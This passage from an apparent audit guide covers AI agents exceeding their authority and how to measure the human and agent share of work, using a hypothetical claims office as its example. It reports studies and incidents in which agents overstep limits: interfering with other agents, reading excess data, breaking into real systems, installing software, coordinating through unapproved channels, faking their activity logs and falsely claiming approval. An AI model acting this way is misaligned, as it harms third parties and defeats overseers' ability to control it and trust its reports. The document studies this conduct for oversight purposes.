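No agent touched the other's pipeline in the 624 runs where the list omitted that action, even though the agents still had the tool for it. Their permissions were the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference. The zeros for GLM-5 are slightly weaker evidence than they look, because the model returned no text in about a third of its calls in two of those conditions. In an earlier, smaller trial, it also committed a violation in one of ten runs without the option listed.

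Suppose two agents in the claims office have identical payment accounts, but one agent's menu lists payment for every open claim and the other's lists it only for that agent's own claims. The auditor should test the first agent more heavily.

The violation rate also depends on the model. In a second setting, a queue of security incidents, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered with the other agent's incident in 9 of 10 runs when the list stated the effect. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, committed no violations in 100 runs, but that total combines both models and all their conditions, including some in which the older models rarely or never overstepped. Each newer model had only ten runs in the condition where the older models interfered 9 times out of 10, and a model with a true violation rate of 26% would still complete ten runs without a violation about 5% of the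 time.

About 88% of the newer models' refusals cited harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned ownership or scope, so these models might be less careful where overstepping seems harmless. An office that changes its model shouldn't assume that last year's violation rate still applies.

### Harm within authority

Kanchi's incident queue also shows that an agent can do harm without violating its scope. Each agent had to resolve one incident and needed a turn at a shared escalation slot, which went to the incident with the highest severity. In a revised version, the schedule left enough time for both agents to finish. Without a safeguard, Sonnet 4.5 still interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. A monitor that refused every action on another agent's incident reduced both figures to zero.

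An agent could gain the same advantage by overstating the severity of its own incident. Setting that severity was part of its job, so the monitor allowed the change. A second safeguard, in which another AI model approved or refused each action, also allowed it. Kanchi reports five such cases with a safeguard running. In one, the other agent missed its deadline.

The same thing could happen in the claims office if two agents shared a fraud-checking service that took urgent claims first. An agent that marked routine claims as urgent would delay the other agent's claims, and some claimants would get their money late. If the delegation schedule let each agent set the urgency of its own claims without conditions, the authority audit would find nothing wrong.

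The office could write a definition of "urgent" into the schedule, which would make a false label a violation. The auditor would then need evidence from someone other than the agent, such as the claimant's original report. But no definition can cover every harmful use of a legitimate power, so an office with no violations should still look into late payments and complaints.

### Reading more than the task needs

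Agents can also overstep by reading more data than a task requires. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found this more often than the other violations they looked for, which were using forbidden tools, widening the task and continuing after it should have ended. They tested 13 models on 648 tasks, in 25,207 runs. In a typical task, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies a contact record that is enough to write it. The agent oversteps if it also searches the customer's private history and a manager's mailbox. Software counted a violation if a run included any tool call on that task's forbidden list.

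The six models that completed at least 90% of their tasks committed violations in 43% to 61% of their runs. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest violation rate, at 3%, but it completed only 27% of its tasks and may have had few chances to overstep. The tasks seldom forced a violation, since in 86% of those analysed at least one run completed the work without one.

For the three models with violation rates above 50%, a task that produced at least one violation did so in about 83% to 86% of attempts. An auditor who finds one improper search should therefore check every other case of the same kind before sampling more cases at random.

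In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined how the wording of a request affects how much unnecessary data an agent reads. They wrote 720 requests in fields such as banking and healthcare, and compared the tools an agent chose with the smallest set that could fulfil each request. For example, an agent needs only one tool to look up a current-account balance, but it may also fetch the savings balance and recent transactions.

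The seven models used between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as they needed. They used almost no excess tools when requests were precise, but about 2.7 times the necessary number when the same requests were vague. An exact list of permitted tools nearly eliminated the excess. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, the models used more of them, roughly in proportion to the number added. An office that gives its agent vague instructions and wide access to files should therefore expect it to read more files unnecessarily.

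People who reviewed 340 of the excess calls judged 71% unwanted, 12% wanted and the rest neutral. For precise requests, they judged 93% unwanted. Whether reading the extra information exceeds an agent's authority depends on the organisation's policy, which may allow more than the researchers' literal interpretation of each request.

### Stating the limits

Clear limits can help keep agents within their authority. For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 programming tasks in two versions that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the user consented to. One task asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains the only copy of some login details. The researchers used fixed rules to check the agent's commands and the files it changed for actions outside the task.

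In Claude Code, a coding product, removing the paragraph raised the violation rate from 0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had chosen these tasks by hand, and when they also varied other features at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. An office that writes down its limits may therefore see a much smaller improvement than the first result suggests.

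The harness made a larger difference. On a set of 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. An auditor who knows only which model an office uses has little basis for predicting how often its agents overstep.

Clear limits may also fail when an agent can't finish its job within them. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 simulated security tests in which the agent had to retrieve a secret code. The code was always outside the limit stated in the instructions, so any agent that delivered it must have exceeded that limit. Depending on the model, agents delivered the code in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs.

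Those figures leave out agents that exceeded their authority without finding the code, or that found it but didn't submit it. Another AI model therefore read the remaining runs, which raised the estimates to between 13% and 66%. Of the 1,440 runs, 227 submitted the code and the model flagged a further 331. An expert then labelled 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts. The expert found that the model had missed no violations in these runs, but that 14 of the 50 it had flagged contained none. Correcting for such errors lowers the highest estimate only slightly, from 66% to 62%, but cuts the lowest from 13% to about 4%.

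Stating the limits in the style of a formal contract rather than casually made no significant difference overall. Caldwell and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound, because agents usually have some permitted way to reach their goal. But an office can accidentally give an agent a goal it has no permitted way to reach. If a manager tells the claims agent to clear every medium claim by Friday and the handlers who approve them are away until Monday, the agent can't meet the target without a violation. An auditor should look closely at the last days before such a deadline.

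### Why an average rate would mislead

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped its authority. They ran four models on the tasks, in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. This probably overstates the rate for routine work, because the tasks were based on cases in which something had already gone wrong.

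The other experiments differ from this one, and from each other, in what they count and how they tempt the agent:

| Study | What counts as a violation | Temptation | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanchi | Changing another agent's work | A shortcut on the menu, in some conditions | 0–100% |
| Cao and colleagues | Listed cases of excess reading, tool use or extra work | Tasks kept only if trial runs overstepped | 3–61% |
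| Qu and colleagues | Unrequested changes, or reading sensitive files | Traps such as a vital file among rubbish | 0.2–27.7% (500 tasks) |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Any attempt beyond the limit, even if it fails | No permitted way to finish | 13–66% |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | An action that the source case identified as unauthorised | Pressures drawn from real cases | 10.5–26.6% |

(*OVERACT* isn't in the table because its main measure is a ratio of tools, which can't be converted into a share of runs.)

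In their experiment, Cao and colleagues count it as a violation when an agent reads a manager's mailbox to improve an email. Kanchi's experiment would not count this as a violation, because the agent changes nothing. The two rates measure different conduct, so their average would not describe either kind.

Task selection also raises some rates. Cao and colleagues accepted a task only if agents exceeded their authority in at least two of eight trial runs, and they call the result a stress test rather than an estimate of ordinary behaviour. Their detection method may lower the rate, since software that looks for listed violations will miss any that are not on the list. By contrast, the model that judged the security tests flagged too many runs.

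All of these experiments used simulated systems. An agent that recognises a test might behave more carefully than it would with real customers, or might treat the exercise as a game in which the limits don't matter. Caldwell and colleagues couldn't tell which effect was stronger.

Even a rate from real work depends on its unit. The 19 violations the office's auditor found in September are 6.3% of the 300 medium claims, 1.9% of all 1,000 claims, or about 0.1% of the agent's 20,000 actions. Most of the experiments count runs with at least one violation, and a run can contain dozens of actions.

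An agent may have a low violation rate only because it leaves authorised work undone. *DelegationBench* (2026), a study of when agents should ask before acting, cites tests in which models wrongly held back authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

Comparisons within one experiment avoid most of these problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of runs in which they didn't. Consulting the user may not explain the difference, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are obvious. More reasoning effort made almost no difference to how often agents overstepped. They overstepped nearly as often when the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%). An audit that starts from complaints will therefore miss many violations, since people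 rarely complain about actions that do no visible damage.

The claims office would do better to estimate its expected rate from its own records. Software can check every payment in the first month against the approval log. The experiments can then help the auditor choose which other actions to examine by hand, such as those that followed a vague instruction.

### Three incidents from 2026

Reports on real incidents show how violations are discovered and how long that can take. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers tests of hacking skill on the company's Claude models. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In six runs, the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

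The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and had found all three cases by the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. The evidence was in the test transcripts, which nobody had searched for such incidents.

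Anthropic reviewed 141,006 transcripts, which showed which models were involved, what they did and the reasoning they wrote down. One model recognised that its target was real and continued, while the newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it still hadn't reached the third organisation, and an outside review had yet to take place. Six runs in 141,006 is not a general violation rate, because Anthropic was looking for only one kind of conduct.

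The models' access to other companies' systems was unauthorised, even though their instructions set no limits on where they could search. Anthropic had no right to let anyone into those systems, and nobody can delegate authority they don't have. An auditor who had only the instructions might conclude that the question of authority couldn't be decided. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, which may well be right about the cause but doesn't make the access authorised.

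In the case that prompted this review, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' activity records were less dependable; *AI Safety* (2026), a comparison of several incidents, reports that the agents found ways to make a record show a different command from the one they had run. An investigator therefore needs traces from the systems the agents reached.

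The third incident was much smaller and happened in everyday use. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without permission. The researcher in charge noticed after 12 minutes and told it to stop, which it did. The agent said it had taken the word "continue" as authorisation, but that is only its own account.

About 18 hours after the incident began, a second agent reviewing the first one's work found an unauthorised software package and removed it. Days later, a detailed examination found 107 unauthorised folders on the disk and a damaged index that no longer listed 17 of the first agent's original skills. If the investigation had ended when the second agent removed the package, the report would have described only one unauthorised installation.

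Other violations may never reach an incident report. *The Agent Knew* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents in everyday use merged changes into shared code without authorisation and falsely claimed to have approval. An auditor who accepted the agents' own statements would have passed those changes.

Monitoring can also miss some of what agents do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a trial review in which METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only work done through Claude Code and missed calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a job. An office that reports no violations should therefore state what share of its agents' actions it checked.

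## What mix of human and agent work was designed, and when does a departure matter?

A mix audit relies on the designed mix, management's written plan for dividing the work between people and agents, just as an authority audit relies on the delegation schedule. A statement such as "People and AI will work in partnership" can't serve as a designed mix, because no record could show a departure from it.

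### Who does what at each step

Engineers divided work between people and machines long before language models existed. At first they used Fitts's lists, which set out what each does better. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) argues that these lists led designers to think about replacing people instead of combining their work with a machine's. It also cites Dekker and Woods, who argue that the levels of automation designers use wrongly assume technology can simply take a person's place. For example, when an agent drafts a claims office's letters, the handlers take on the new task of checking the drafts.

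Designers can divide each task into stages instead of assigning the whole task to a human or an agent. *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021) divides a care robot's tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it.

Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a white paper from a workshop of academics, companies and regulators, take a similar approach to AI agents. They want organisations to record what agents may generate, recommend, decide or execute, where people review, authorise or override, and how the workflow handles unfamiliar cases and failures. The claims office's record could look like this:

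| Claims | Proposes | Decides | Pays | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, agent's share | Agent | Agent | Agent | A handler checks a weekly sample |
| Small, people's share | Handler | Handler | Handler | A senior handler checks a weekly sample |
| Medium | Agent | Handler | Agent | A manager checks a monthly sample |
| Large | Handler | Manager | Agent, after the decision | A second manager, before payment |
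| Any claim the agent can't classify | Handler | Handler or manager, by size | Handler | As for its size |

If the design said only that people and agents share the medium claims, an auditor couldn't tell whether an agent that decides a medium claim has departed from the design.

Wu and colleagues choose who fills each cell by asking whether a qualified person could inspect the output and spot a failure, whether anyone could correct an error before it did serious harm, and what a wrong or delayed decision would cause. A small repair claim does well on all three, because the invoice shows the cost, the office can make up an underpayment the next day, and at most £1,000 is at stake. A claim for a flooded house does much worse. The questions don't produce a cut-off such as £1,000, and Wu and colleagues leave thresholds to each sector.

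Handing a whole step to an agent may not save time. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared 48 people with four agent frameworks on 16 work tasks. People who fitted AI into their existing workflow were 24.3% more efficient, but those who had AI automate the work were 17.7% slower, mostly because they had to check and debug the results. Newer agents may need less checking. The study suggests giving agents the steps that are easy to program and people the steps that agents do poorly.

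### A minimum of human work

The easiest tasks to delegate tend to be frequent, clearly defined and easy to check. Wu and colleagues point out that junior staff learn to judge an agent's output by doing these same tasks. A design can therefore work well at first and fail years later, when the reviewers have never done the work themselves. Anthropic's hiring suggests how the supply of reviewers with that experience could shrink. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires, and about a third of the machine-learning managers it surveyed were hiring less because of AI.

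The claims office's plan leaves 60 small claims a month to people so that they stay in practice. To make this auditable, the office also needs a minimum. Suppose it has nine handlers and requires each to settle at least five small claims a month, or 45 in all.

The office should write down the reason for the minimum, because the reason determines how to count. If the aim is to keep every handler in practice, an office-wide minimum isn't enough, since one handler could settle all 45 claims. A percentage is also unsuitable, because it would require fewer claims in a quiet month, when the handlers need just as much practice.

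The reason also determines which claims count. Wu and colleagues give the example of a social survey with an AI interviewer. They want researchers to draft the protocols and do the first coding of the answers themselves, because an AI's draft can anchor their judgement. The practice claims should likewise reach the handlers without a proposal from the agent. Five claims a month is a guess, since Wu and colleagues don't say how much practice is enough. The office could use planted errors to check whether its handlers are losing their skill.

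### A share of what?

The share of agents in the office can change without affecting who settles which claims. A manager may want the office to be "40% agents", and with nine handlers and six running copies of the agent, it already meets that target. If an engineer starts three more copies to clear a backlog, the share rises to 50%, and when all the copies stop for the night it falls to zero.

Agents can also start other agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents that delegate dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Dividing that number by the company's headcount would be a poor way to measure who does the work.

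Counting only the people doesn't help much either. Wu and colleagues cite research from Singapore in which firms reported redesigning roles (18.9%) far more often than cutting staff (6.2%), so an auditor who looked only at headcount would have missed most of the change.

The designed month at the claims office gives a different share in each unit:

| Unit | Agent's designed share | Main weakness |
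|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10% with one copy running, 40% with six | Copies start and stop at will |
| Claims | 54% | A scratched door counts as much as a burnt-out kitchen |
| Decisions | 27%, if small, medium and large claims take one, three and five decisions each | Someone has to define a decision |
| Hours | Low, because the agent works in minutes | A faster model lowers the share while settling the same claims |
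| Cost | Depends on wages and the price of the model | A price cut lowers the share without moving any work |

Published figures for Anthropic differ just as widely. Mint reports that the company's Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a much higher figure for code. Financial Express reports that by August, agents working under employees' direction put in about six times as many hours as those employees, which would make the agents' share of the hours about 86%. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one, or 95%.

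These figures can all be correct because they measure different things, but the hours may overstate how much the agents worked. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which covers the same company report, says that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include that waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours for each human hour, and their share falls from 86% to about 55%.

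The right unit depends on what the office wants to control. Claims suit this office because it cares who decides each one. An office that wants to know whether agents have reduced the staff's workload needs a labour account, which counts all the human hours a process takes. An office can track several units as long as it states which one the tolerance applies to.

### Between "a person did it" and "the agent did it"

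An office that has chosen a unit for counting work must still decide whom to credit when work is shared. This office credited medium claims to the handlers who decide them.

Engineers have built many scales for work that is neither fully manual nor fully automated. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) describes a well-known one by Parasuraman and colleagues, with ten levels from manual operation to full autonomy. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 5 for AI research tasks. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

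*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies this scale to Anthropic's own research. The 26% is the share of work at level 4. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The share counted as AI's work for that month is therefore over 90% if counting starts at level 3, 26% if it starts at level 4, and zero if it starts at level 5. A designed mix that uses a scale has to state in advance the level at which counting starts.

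A scale can also measure how much involvement people want. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) use a Human Agency Scale that runs from H1, where the agent handles a task alone, through H3, an equal partnership, to H5, where the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks and had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. On 47.5% of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 most often.

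A manager could use such a survey to see where staff are likely to resist a design. But the survey question was about how much collaboration a task would need, so workers' answers may reflect what they thought AI could do in early 2025 as well as what they wanted. The ratings would also make poor audit criteria, because the experts agreed only moderately on the levels (0.511, where 1 is complete agreement). Two auditors could easily disagree about whether a claim was H2 or H3. Epoch AI likewise calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

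An auditor can check a level of automation more easily if the office defines it by what the agent may do. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a study of systems that people and machines control together, defines each level by the set of actions open to the automation. At the claims office, one level could let the agent read files and draft proposals, the next could let it pay with a grant, and another could let it settle small claims alone. The auditor then looks for actions that aren't on the list for that level. But a medium claim still counts as the handler's decision under this method, even if the handler approved it without reading it. If that happens often, the agent decides a larger share of claims than is reported.

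### How much departure to tolerate

Some departure from the designed mix happens by chance. If the office's software sends each small claim to the agent with a probability of 90%, then in a month with 600 small claims, the number the agent receives has a standard deviation of √(600 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 7.3 claims. The agent's share will be within 2.5 percentage points of 90% in roughly 19 months out of 20. A narrower tolerance would often cause false alarms. If the software instead sends every tenth small claim to a person, the share barely varies by chance and the tolerance can be tighter.

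Suppose the office assigns claims randomly and accepts an agent share of between 87.5% and 92.5% of small claims. The tolerance for medium and large claims is zero, because the agent has no authority to decide them. The minimum of 45 practice claims has no tolerance either. In a month with 600 small claims, the minimum has no effect, because even an agent share of 92.5% leaves 45 to people. With 400 small claims, the same share would leave 30, so the minimum protects the handlers' practice when business is slow.

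The tolerance also depends on the period measured. With about 150 small claims a week, chance alone would often move the agent's share by up to five points. Over a year, chance matters much less, but eleven normal months could hide one in which the agent settled every small claim.

The office should apply its tolerance to each class of claim instead of to the overall 54%. Suppose 500 small, 400 medium and 100 large claims arrive, and the agent settles all the small claims and 40 of the medium ones. Its share is exactly 54%, even though the handlers got no practice on small claims and the agent decided 40 claims that the design reserved for people.

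### Where September's 14 points came from

The office's September audit shows how to find the causes of a departure. The claims that arrived were smaller on average than the plan assumed:

| Class | Claims planned | Claims received | Agent's share by design | Settled by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 600 | 700 | 90% | 658 (94%) |
| Medium | 300 | 220 | 0% | 22 (10%) |
| Large | 100 | 80 | 0% | 0 |
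| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 54% | 680 (68%) |

The auditor found no approval for the 22 medium claims, of which 19 are confirmed violations and 3 are undecidable because their records were lost. If the lost records contained approvals, those 3 claims count as human work and the agent's share was 67.7%. The 19 confirmed violations are 8.6% of the medium claims received and 6.3% of the number planned.

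The agent's share was 14 percentage points higher than designed, partly because more small claims arrived and partly because the agent took more of the claims within each class. For each class, let *w* be the planned fraction of all claims that fall in it and *a* the fraction of them that the agent should settle. Let *W* and *A* be the actual fractions. Then, adding over the classes:

actual share − designed share = Σ (*W* − *w*) × *a* + Σ *W* × (*A* − *a*)

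The sum with (*W* − *w*) measures the effect of the change in the mix of claims. Small claims rose from 60% to 70% of the total, which adds 0.10 × 0.90, or 9 points. The other classes add nothing because the agent's designed share of them is zero.

The sum with (*A* − *a*) measures the effect of who settled the claims. Small claims add 0.70 × 0.04, or 2.8 percentage points, and medium claims add 0.22 × 0.10, or 2.2 points, for a total of 5 points.

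A month of minor storms may explain the 9 points, in which case nobody at the office departed from the plan. But the auditor should first check how claims came to be classed as small. If the agent valued £1,100 repairs at £990, it would have turned medium claims into small ones, and the formula would attribute the effect to the claims that arrived. An unusually high number of settlements just below £1,000 would be a warning sign.

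The split also depends on the formula. If the office calculated the effect of the arriving claims using the agent's actual shares, and the effect of who settled them using the planned volumes, it would get 8.6 and 5.4 points instead of 9 and 5. The difference is small here, but the office should choose its formula before it sees the results.

The formula also treats the list of work as fixed, although agents can add to it. A reader of a blog by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that the fraction of work done by AI does not reflect how AI changes the work a company does. Financial Express describes an Anthropic sales representative who used AI to build a customised dashboard in a few hours. Similarly, if the claims agent started sending 2,000 progress updates that nobody had sent before, its share of the office's letters would jump even though no work had moved from people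 to the agent. The office should report new kinds of work separately until it has added them to the design.

### Combining the findings

The agent should have settled 90% of September's 700 small claims, or 630, but it settled 658. The 28 extra claims were within its authority, which covers all small claims, but they took its share beyond the tolerance. They also left only 42 claims for the handlers, so at least one handler must have settled fewer than five.

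The medium claims raise both issues, because the design reserved them for people and the schedule required a person's approval. A claim can also fit the mix but exceed the agent's authority, which is the reverse of the 28 extra claims. Suppose a £700 small claim was under fraud investigation, and the schedule barred the agent from paying such claims. If the agent paid it anyway, it would still count towards the agent's 90% like any other small claim.

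| | Within the designed mix | Outside the designed mix |
|---|---|---|
| Within authority | 629 small claims | 28 small claims |
| Outside authority | 1 small claim under fraud investigation | 19 medium claims |

The 3 undecidable medium claims can't be placed in the table yet. If a handler approved them, they comply with both the schedule and the mix. Otherwise, they belong with the 19.

The auditor can list the 19 medium claims by number, and a manager can review each one and decide whether to recover the money. No one can say which small claims were the 28 extra ones, because each was proper by itself and only the total was too high, so the office has to correct the routing instead. Adding the two figures together and reporting 47 faults would therefore be misleading.

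The findings may still have a common cause. If several handlers were away in the same week, someone may have sent the agent more small claims and switched off the approval step for medium ones. The auditor should compare the dates of the two changes before recommending separate fixes.

### Changing the design

Sometimes a departure means the design is out of date. Wu and colleagues suggest using workflow records to decide whether to expand, revise or discontinue a deployment. If small claims stay at about 700 a month, the office should revise its planned volumes. The agent's designed share would then be 63%, though its share of small claims would still be 90%.

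Giving the agent more authority requires stronger evidence. Even if all 19 unauthorised payments were for the right amount, that would be weak evidence for letting the agent decide medium claims alone. Its true error rate could still be almost 15%, and it may have acted alone only on easy claims. The office could learn more by having the agent propose settlements for a few hundred medium claims while handlers decide the same claims without seeing the proposals. It could then investigate any differences, since the handlers won't always be right.

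Like a new version of the delegation schedule, a new design should apply only from the date management adopts it. Raising the agent's designed share of small claims in October wouldn't make up for the practice the handlers missed in September.

Staff shortages and busy periods call for some flexibility. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) contrasts a fixed division of work with a dynamic one, which moves tasks between people and machines according to the situation and the operator's mental load. It warns that a dynamic division makes it harder to determine who has authority and responsibility. The claims office could deal with this problem by letting a duty manager send all small claims to the agent for up to five working days when two or more handlers are absent. The manager would have to record the start, end and reason, and the handlers would still have to reach their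 minimum by the end of the month. Without those conditions, management could use the rule to excuse almost any departure.

The design may also need to change when the audit finds no departure from it. For example, if handlers keep approving planted errors in medium claims, the office should consider having them assess some of those claims from scratch.

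## How is the actual share of human and agent work measured?

The claims office reported that its agent settled 68% of September's claims alone. That figure comes from the claims system, which records who settled each claim. The system answers that question well, but it has no entry for a supplier's employee who typed in the invoices, or for a handler who asked a private chatbot what a roof repair should cost. An auditor can look for such work in other evidence, although every kind has its own errors:

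| Evidence | What it can show | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and contractor lists | Whom the office pays, and for how many hours | They leave out suppliers' staff and don't show which process the hours went into |
| Agent register (a list of agents and their owners) | Which agents the office has approved | It doesn't show how much work each agent did, and it omits agents that staff set up themselves |
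| Event logs | Who took each step | Work outside the logged systems leaves no entry |
| Authorship marks on documents and code | Which items an AI tool helped to produce | People can remove a mark, and it doesn't show how much the tool wrote |
| Time records | Hours spent on each task | People often fill them in late and from memory |
| Spending | Wages, model fees and suppliers' bills | Agents cost little, so their share looks small |
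| Surveys | Work that no system records | People misjudge their own work or conceal part of it |
| Direct observation | How people and agents do the work | It covers few people, who may behave differently while someone watches |

Some of these errors are large. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found that agents cost 90.4% to 96.2% less than people on the same tasks. If agents had done half of those tasks and people the other half, the agents would have accounted for only about 4% to 9% of the spending.

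Counts of logged actions can also overstate the human share of the work. The researchers recorded each person's mouse clicks, keystrokes and screen. Even after they merged consecutive keystrokes and scrolls, a person took 981 actions per task on average, while an agent took 34. If one person and one agent each finished a task, the person would have taken 97% of the actions. This is partly because a person's action might be typing a short phrase, while an agent can write a whole file in one action.

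Direct observation can, however, pick up work that nobody reports. The same recordings showed that about a quarter of the human activities involved AI tools. Participants were free to use any tools they liked, but staff at an office that bans AI tools might hide them from an observer. Recording everyone's screen all month would also be intrusive and expensive, so an office would probably do better to observe a few volunteers for a few days and use the results to check its other figures.

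Surveys cost less, but accurate answers are hard to get. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and its own earlier research showing that answers to similar surveys are poorly calibrated. That survey was part of an argument about risk, but an office that asks "What share of your work did AI do last month?" would have much the same problem, because each handler would have to choose a unit of measurement, remember the month and then guess. Handlers would find it easier to answer a question about one particular claim from the day before.

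### Reconstructing the work from an event log

Event logs are usually the best starting point because they cover every claim. Process mining is a set of methods for reconstructing how work was done from such a log. Every entry needs a case number, the name of a step and a time. For a mix audit, it also needs the name of whoever took the step. Two of the office's claims might look like this:

| Time | Claim | Step | Taken by |
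|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | 3107 (small) | Propose £640 | Agent |
| 09:03 | 3107 | Pay £640 | Agent |
| 09:05 | 3112 (medium) | Propose £2,100 | Agent |
| 10:40 | 3112 | Change to £1,900 | Handler |
| 10:41 | 3112 | Approve £1,900 | Handler |
| 10:42 | 3112 | Pay £1,900 | Agent |

The software groups the entries by claim, sorts them by time and counts how many claims followed each path. The auditor then compares the paths with the design. A medium claim that goes from proposal to payment without a handler's decision is easy to spot, so the office could have found September's 22 unapproved claims this way without knowing what to look for.

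The paths also show work that a monthly total leaves out. In September, handlers reopened 50 claims after the agent had paid them. The claims system credits those claims to the agent, although people spent time correcting them.

However, an event log is a poor record of effort. On claim 3112, 95 minutes passed between the agent's proposal and the handler's change, but the handler may have spent an hour of that time on the claim or only five minutes.

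The auditor also has to define steps for people and agents at the same level of detail. An agent's software may log every file the agent opens, while the claims system logs a handler's work only when the handler presses "save". *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* describes one way to make the two comparable. Software split each recording of a person or agent at work wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged neighbouring pieces that had the same purpose and labelled each resulting step with its goal, such as "apply formatting to data sheet".

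A language model also checked the results. It judged that the actions matched the stated goal in 92.8% of the people's steps and 95.6% of the agents'. But it judged only 83.8% of the people's steps to be clearly distinct from neighbouring steps, compared with 98.1% of the agents'. The method may therefore count some human steps twice, so it seems safer for studying how people work than for calculating their exact share of the work.

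### Checking the log against the bill

The auditor can check the office's log against the bill from its language model supplier. The log records 42 small claims as settled by a handler in September. These are the practice claims, which the office sends to its handlers without a proposal from the agent.

Suppose the bill lists every call to the model, and that the office's software attaches a claim number to each call. The auditor leaves out the short calls that sort new claims by size and looks for calls that assessed a claim:

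| | The bill lists an assessment | The bill lists no assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The log names a handler (42 small claims) | 12 | 30 |
| The log names the agent (658 small claims) | 653 | 5 |

On 12 of the practice claims, a handler probably asked the agent for a figure before settling. The handler still made the decision, so the agent's share stays at 68%. But the handlers practised working unaided on only 30 claims, and the minimum is 45.

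For the five claims with no assessment, a person may have used the agent's account, or the bill may be incomplete. If people settled all five, the agent's share falls from 68% to 67.5%. In this case, the cross-check has little effect on the share of claims but greatly changes the finding about practice.

The bill is a useful check on the log because the supplier counts calls so it can charge for them, and the office's engineers can't edit the supplier's records.

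If a handler uses a private chatbot on a phone, that use doesn't appear on the bill. Wu and colleagues point out that official statistics on AI adoption also miss such unofficial use, and they recommend combining employers' answers with employee surveys, administrative records and interviews. At the office, an anonymous survey might show that three of the nine handlers use a private tool. The auditor would then know that the log overstates unaided human work, but not by how much.

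Authorship marks can help measure agents' share of the work on documents and code. Some coding tools add a line naming the tool to each commit (a saved set of changes). According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public commits, or 2.6 million a week, on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A count based on such marks would miss commits where a programmer had removed the line, as well as code pasted from a chat window. It would also credit a whole commit to a tool that had corrected only one comma. A figure for public commits excludes companies' private code.

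### The people behind an automated service

Hidden human work can distort the measured shares far more than hidden agent work can, because an entire service described as automated may depend on a supplier's staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, has brought two cases involving such claims of automation.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took orders at drive-through windows. In filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that the system eliminated human order taking. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) reports that in the original version of Presto's own technology, software turned each customer's speech into text, and workers in countries such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed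 a worker to enter about 70% of orders.

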